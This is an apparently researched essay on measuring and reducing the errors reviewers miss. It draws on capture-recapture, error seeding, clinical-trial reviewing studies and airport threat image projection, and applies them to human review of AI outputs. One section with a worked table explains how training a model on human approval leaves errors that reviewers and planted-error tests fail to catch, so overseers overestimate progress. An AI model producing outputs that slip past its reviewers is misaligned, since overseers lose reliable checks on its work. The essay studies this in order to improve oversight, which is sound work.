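Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that capture-recapture tends to underestimate the remaining faults, and report that a correction based on past experience improved the estimates. Most of the later evaluations that Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* recommended a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. No version can reliably count errors that reviewers have almost no chance of finding, because those errors don't appear on anyone's list.

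*Fault-Based Testing* suggests comparing estimates derived in different ways. That is sensible, but agreement between these two methods would be only mildly reassuring, because both underestimate the number of errors when many of the real ones are hard to find.

### Do planted errors stand for real ones?

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a direct test of the assumptions behind error seeding. The experimenters took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job, and made 408 copies with one planted error each. They then measured how long each copy ran before it failed.

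Some errors showed up quickly and others took much longer, among both the planted errors and the programs' own. The experimenters took this as evidence that planted and real errors are about equally hard to find overall. But errors of the same type also differed widely in difficulty, so planting the right number of each type doesn't guarantee a fair test. A few planted errors also corrected real ones.

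Planted errors can also help reveal real ones. The textbook chapter uses a short program that one of its authors regularly ran and believed to be correct. One planted fault survived a test that should have exposed it, because the original program failed the same test in the same way. The authors discovered the real fault as a result.

These were tests of running software, where a fault can cause a crash that alerts the tester, but a reader gets no such help. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues tested how well readers find errors that nobody planted. They chose a published study of a stem-cell treatment for heart failure in which they had already found 37 discrepancies, or statements that could not both be true. For instance, the study reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which would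 be 36.2 people. Some patients attended check-ups after the study had recorded them as dead or lost to follow-up.

Cole's team asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. On average, readers found 4.7% of them, and 62% of readers found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the discrepancy that was found most often. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a scale that has no negative values. Readers also found two discrepancies that the team had missed in a long analysis, bringing the known total to 39.

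The readers found an average of 1.8 discrepancies each. The BMJ's reviewers caught about 29% of planted errors. An overseer who assumed the same rate for these readers would have estimated that the paper contained six discrepancies.

That comparison exaggerates the difference between planted and natural errors, because the readers also differed. Half were medical students, and those who reported their time typically spent about 20 minutes. Only 30% later described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables, and many had been reading the results for their conclusions. Effort and experience don't fully explain the misses, though, since readers who had published research and spent at least the typical time still found only 11.5%.

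There is also a general reason to expect natural errors in a published paper to be hard to find. The authors, reviewers and editors all had a chance to remove them, so most that remain are ones they all missed. An error that an experimenter has just inserted has not been through any of those checks.

Many errors evidently survive peer review. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged an average of 4.66 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in 2,500 papers accepted by three leading AI venues. At NeurIPS, one of the three, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most of the flagged mistakes were minor, but 24% to 36% of the papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how readers understand the results.

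We can use error seeding to estimate how many mistakes the checker missed. Since people confirmed 83% of the flags they examined, about 3.9 of the 4.66 flags per paper should be real mistakes. The checker found 60% of planted mistakes, so if it finds natural ones at the same rate, each paper has about 6.5 in total. If it finds natural mistakes at only half that rate, the total is about 13.

### Why approval training widens the gap

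Training a model on human approval also filters out errors that reviewers catch. The errors that remain are the ones least like those an experimenter would think to plant, especially if the experimenter gets ideas from mistakes that reviewers have caught before.

In the earlier worked example where reviewers approve every correct answer, they catch 40% of the original model's errors. Suppose an overseer plants errors in the same mix and keeps using that mix after two rounds of training.

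| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 231 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers catch | 160 | 37 |
| Estimated wrong outputs, using the 40% rate | 400 | 92 |
| Estimated number missed | 240 | 55 |
| Actual number missed | 240 | 194 |

The estimate is exactly right before training. After training, the overseer would conclude that the model had eliminated more than three quarters of its errors, when the true figure was less than half. The reviewers would still catch 40% of the planted errors, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

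Overseers could reduce this bias by replacing the planted errors as the model changes. They could have experts check a random sample of the current model's outputs slowly, with every available tool, and use the errors the experts find to test ordinary reviewers. *Fault-Based Testing* similarly recommends basing planted software faults on data about real ones instead of guesses.

Experts can also estimate the error rate directly by thoroughly checking a random sample. If they find 46 wrong outputs in a sample of 200, about 23% of the model's outputs are wrong. This estimate doesn't depend on how many errors the ordinary reviewers catch. But the check takes a lot of expert work, and it requires someone who can find the errors given enough time. There may be no such person for the hardest judgements in AI safety research.

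### Giving someone a specific job

One of the more promising attempts to reduce what reviewers miss is COBPeer, an online tool that takes a reviewer through nine questions about a report of a randomised trial. Eight cover items on the CONSORT checklist. The ninth is whether the authors switched their primary outcome, the main result they had said in advance they would measure. The reviewer answers this one by comparing the manuscript with the trial's public registration.

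Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested COBPeer on 119 manuscripts that journals had already reviewed. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial, gave them a short online course, and had each use the tool to assess one manuscript in at most 30 minutes. Two experienced researchers decided which answers were right. The novices got an average of 6.39 of the nine questions right, compared with 5.03 for all of a manuscript's original reviewers combined.

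Those averages make the two groups look more alike than they were, because a reviewer who says nothing about a complete description is counted as correct. The detection and false alarm rates are more informative. The table also includes the sensitivity (d′) and response criterion (c) calculated from those rates.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information, usual review | 20% | 23% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
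| Missing information, novices with COBPeer | 86% | 39% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Switched outcome, usual review | 11% | 2% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Switched outcome, novices with COBPeer | 61% | 23% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The novices were much better than the original reviewers at telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones. The original reviewers complained about complete descriptions about as often as incomplete ones, though nobody had asked them to judge each item, and some may have wanted more detail than the experts considered necessary. The novices also caught far more switched outcomes, but mostly because they objected more readily. They were only slightly better at telling switched outcomes from unswitched ones.

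The novices also raised false alarms about 39% of the complete descriptions. That rate might be tolerable in a journal, where an author can answer by pointing to the right paragraph, but so many false alarms would be a heavier burden on someone checking thousands of AI outputs.

Reviewers can misjudge a trial report even when they have a detailed list. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* also reports how the novices did on the course's practice exercises. They got every exercise about trial registration right, and 92% of those about how the researchers produced the random sequence. But they fully solved only 45% of the exercises about blinding and 32% of those about participant flow (the account of everyone who entered or left the trial).

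Reviewers who are only sent a list of items to check seem to do no better than usual. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials in which journals emailed reviewers the ten most important and most often neglected items, with a short description of each, and asked them to check for these. In the first trial, which included 243 published reports of trial results, reports adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, which included 178 published plans for trials, coverage was 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it.

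These trials measured what authors eventually published, not what reviewers noticed, so they aren't directly comparable with the test of COBPeer. Reviewers may have asked for information that authors didn't add. Still, the reminder added a request for reviewers who already had a whole paper to judge, while the novices had no other task and had to answer every question.

Adding a reviewer with a narrow task has had somewhat better results. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, by Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, reports a trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. A senior statistician checked manuscripts against the relevant reporting guidelines. This took a little over an hour per paper and produced 13 or 14 suggestions. Fifty-one randomly chosen papers received this extra review along with the usual ones, and another 41 were meant to receive only the usual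 ones.

Quality improved in 43% of the papers in the first group and 20% in the second. On the main measure, a five-point rating of overall quality, the extra review added 0.25 points, but the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.54) includes zero. Four papers in the second group received the extra review by mistake. When the researchers grouped papers by the reviews each paper actually received, the difference was 0.33 points and statistically significant.

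Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than the ordinary reviewers'. Cobo and colleagues think high methodological standards are hard to meet so late in a study. At that stage, an author can easily add a missing date but not a measurement that nobody took.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined two earlier trials at the same journal that added a statistical reviewer. Adding the reviewer improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98), a moderate effect, while checklists made no clear difference. All three trials measured manuscript quality instead of counting errors, and a single journal is a narrow basis for general advice.

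Attempts to catch differences between a study and its registration show the same contrast between a job and a reminder. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, a trial found no effect from simply sending reviewers information about the registration. *Discrepancy review* describes a procedure in which one person answers the same questions about both the registration and the manuscript, covering 18 features of the study, and then compares the answers. The researchers tested whether journals could carry out the procedure, so there is less evidence on how many discrepancies it would prevent.

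### Training and mentoring

General training is a weaker remedy. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten randomised trials and concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. In the five trials that measured changes in reviewers' quality scores, the combined result slightly favoured the untrained reviewers (by 0.15 standard deviations), though this could be chance. Only the BMJ trial counted the errors reviewers found, and training increased that number slightly. Cochrane has little confidence in most of this evidence because many of the studies were small or left out important information.

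Practice on planted errors seems a natural way to train people. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) tried a version of this in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*. They gave 78 trainee neurologists five manuscripts, each with ten planted errors, to review over about a year. Half the trainees were supposed to discuss their reviews with a mentor, who had a guide to the main teaching points.

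The mentored trainees rated the improvement in their understanding of research methods at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for the others. But both groups did worse on the final knowledge test than on the first, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Their last reviews were also of similar quality, scoring 3.25 and 3.06 out of 5.

Only 44 trainees reviewed the last manuscript, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The trial measured trainees' knowledge and the general quality of their reviews, not the share of planted errors they found. Both groups reviewed manuscripts with planted errors, so the trial tested the effect of mentoring but not the effect of practicing on such manuscripts. It does show that reviewers' own sense of improvement is a poor measure of whether training worked.

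### Fake threats in airport screening

Airports use planted errors to keep screeners alert as well as to test them. Because screeners are more likely to miss threats that rarely appear, many airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was fake.

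In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that threat image projection is meant to make threats more common, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who find too few fake threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fake threats. This may overstate how many real threats they would find, because some fakes are recognisable as fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% showed a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to look for these signs instead of weapons. Planted errors in text could have the same problem if their style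 differs from that of the surrounding passages.

Evidence that planted targets improve detection comes mainly from the laboratory. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The students missed fewer of these Ts when the experimenters mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. False alarms stayed below about 2%. The added displays raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that this increase mattered more than the feedback.

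However, the benefit depended on which targets the experimenters planted. In the second experiment, participants looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. When a fifth of the planted targets were Os, they also improved slightly at finding Os. A third experiment used the same four-to-one mix and tracked participants' eyes. They looked first at shapes resembling the more common planted target, and did not inspect more of the display before giving up.

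These results suggest that planting wrong dates in AI output would help reviewers notice wrong dates, but might not help them notice missing caveats. An overseer would need to plant several kinds of error and change the mix regularly. The planted Ts didn't make people significantly worse at finding Os, though.

Planted errors in real work also need safeguards. The overseer has to remove every planted error, including those the reviewer missed, before anybody uses the document. If reviewers' jobs depend on finding planted errors, they may start objecting to everything, so the overseer should also include items known to be correct and count how often reviewers flag them. Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate, so it could take months to learn whether one reviewer is better than another.

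### Matching the remedy to the error

No single remedy is likely to work for every kind of error. The table pairs each kind with the approach that seems most promising, but experiments have directly tested only some of these pairings.

| Error class | Most promising remedy | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | One person who must answer a question about each required item | COBPeer users found 86% of the missing information, but a list covers only what its authors thought of. |
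| Claims close to the truth | Looking up or recalculating selected claims, with planted near-misses to measure what gets through | Little direct evidence. A general warning may mostly produce more objections. |
| Contradictions between distant passages | Software or an AI reviewer that compares figures throughout the document | Readers missed 95% of the discrepancies in the stem-cell paper even when asked to look for them. |
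| Conclusions stronger than the results | An added statistical reviewer | Manuscripts improved in trials at one journal, but nobody counted these errors separately. |
| Errors that need outside knowledge or context | Someone whose job is to compare the document with a specific outside source | COBPeer users found 61% of switched outcomes. Sending reviewers registration information had no effect in one trial. |
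| Complexity and technical display | A specialist reviewer, or a requirement to present the work more simply | No direct trial with reviewers. |

AI critiques could help with several of these classes of error if the reader can tell whether a criticism is right. They are probably least useful for omissions, which AI reviewers also tend to miss.

Narrow jobs also have a drawback, because a reviewer working through nine questions may overlook a problem that none of them covers. Journals could keep an ordinary reviewer with no checklist alongside the specialised ones. Chauvin and colleagues propose something similar, with junior researchers checking the reporting first so that experienced reviewers can concentrate on the parts of a paper that need their expertise.
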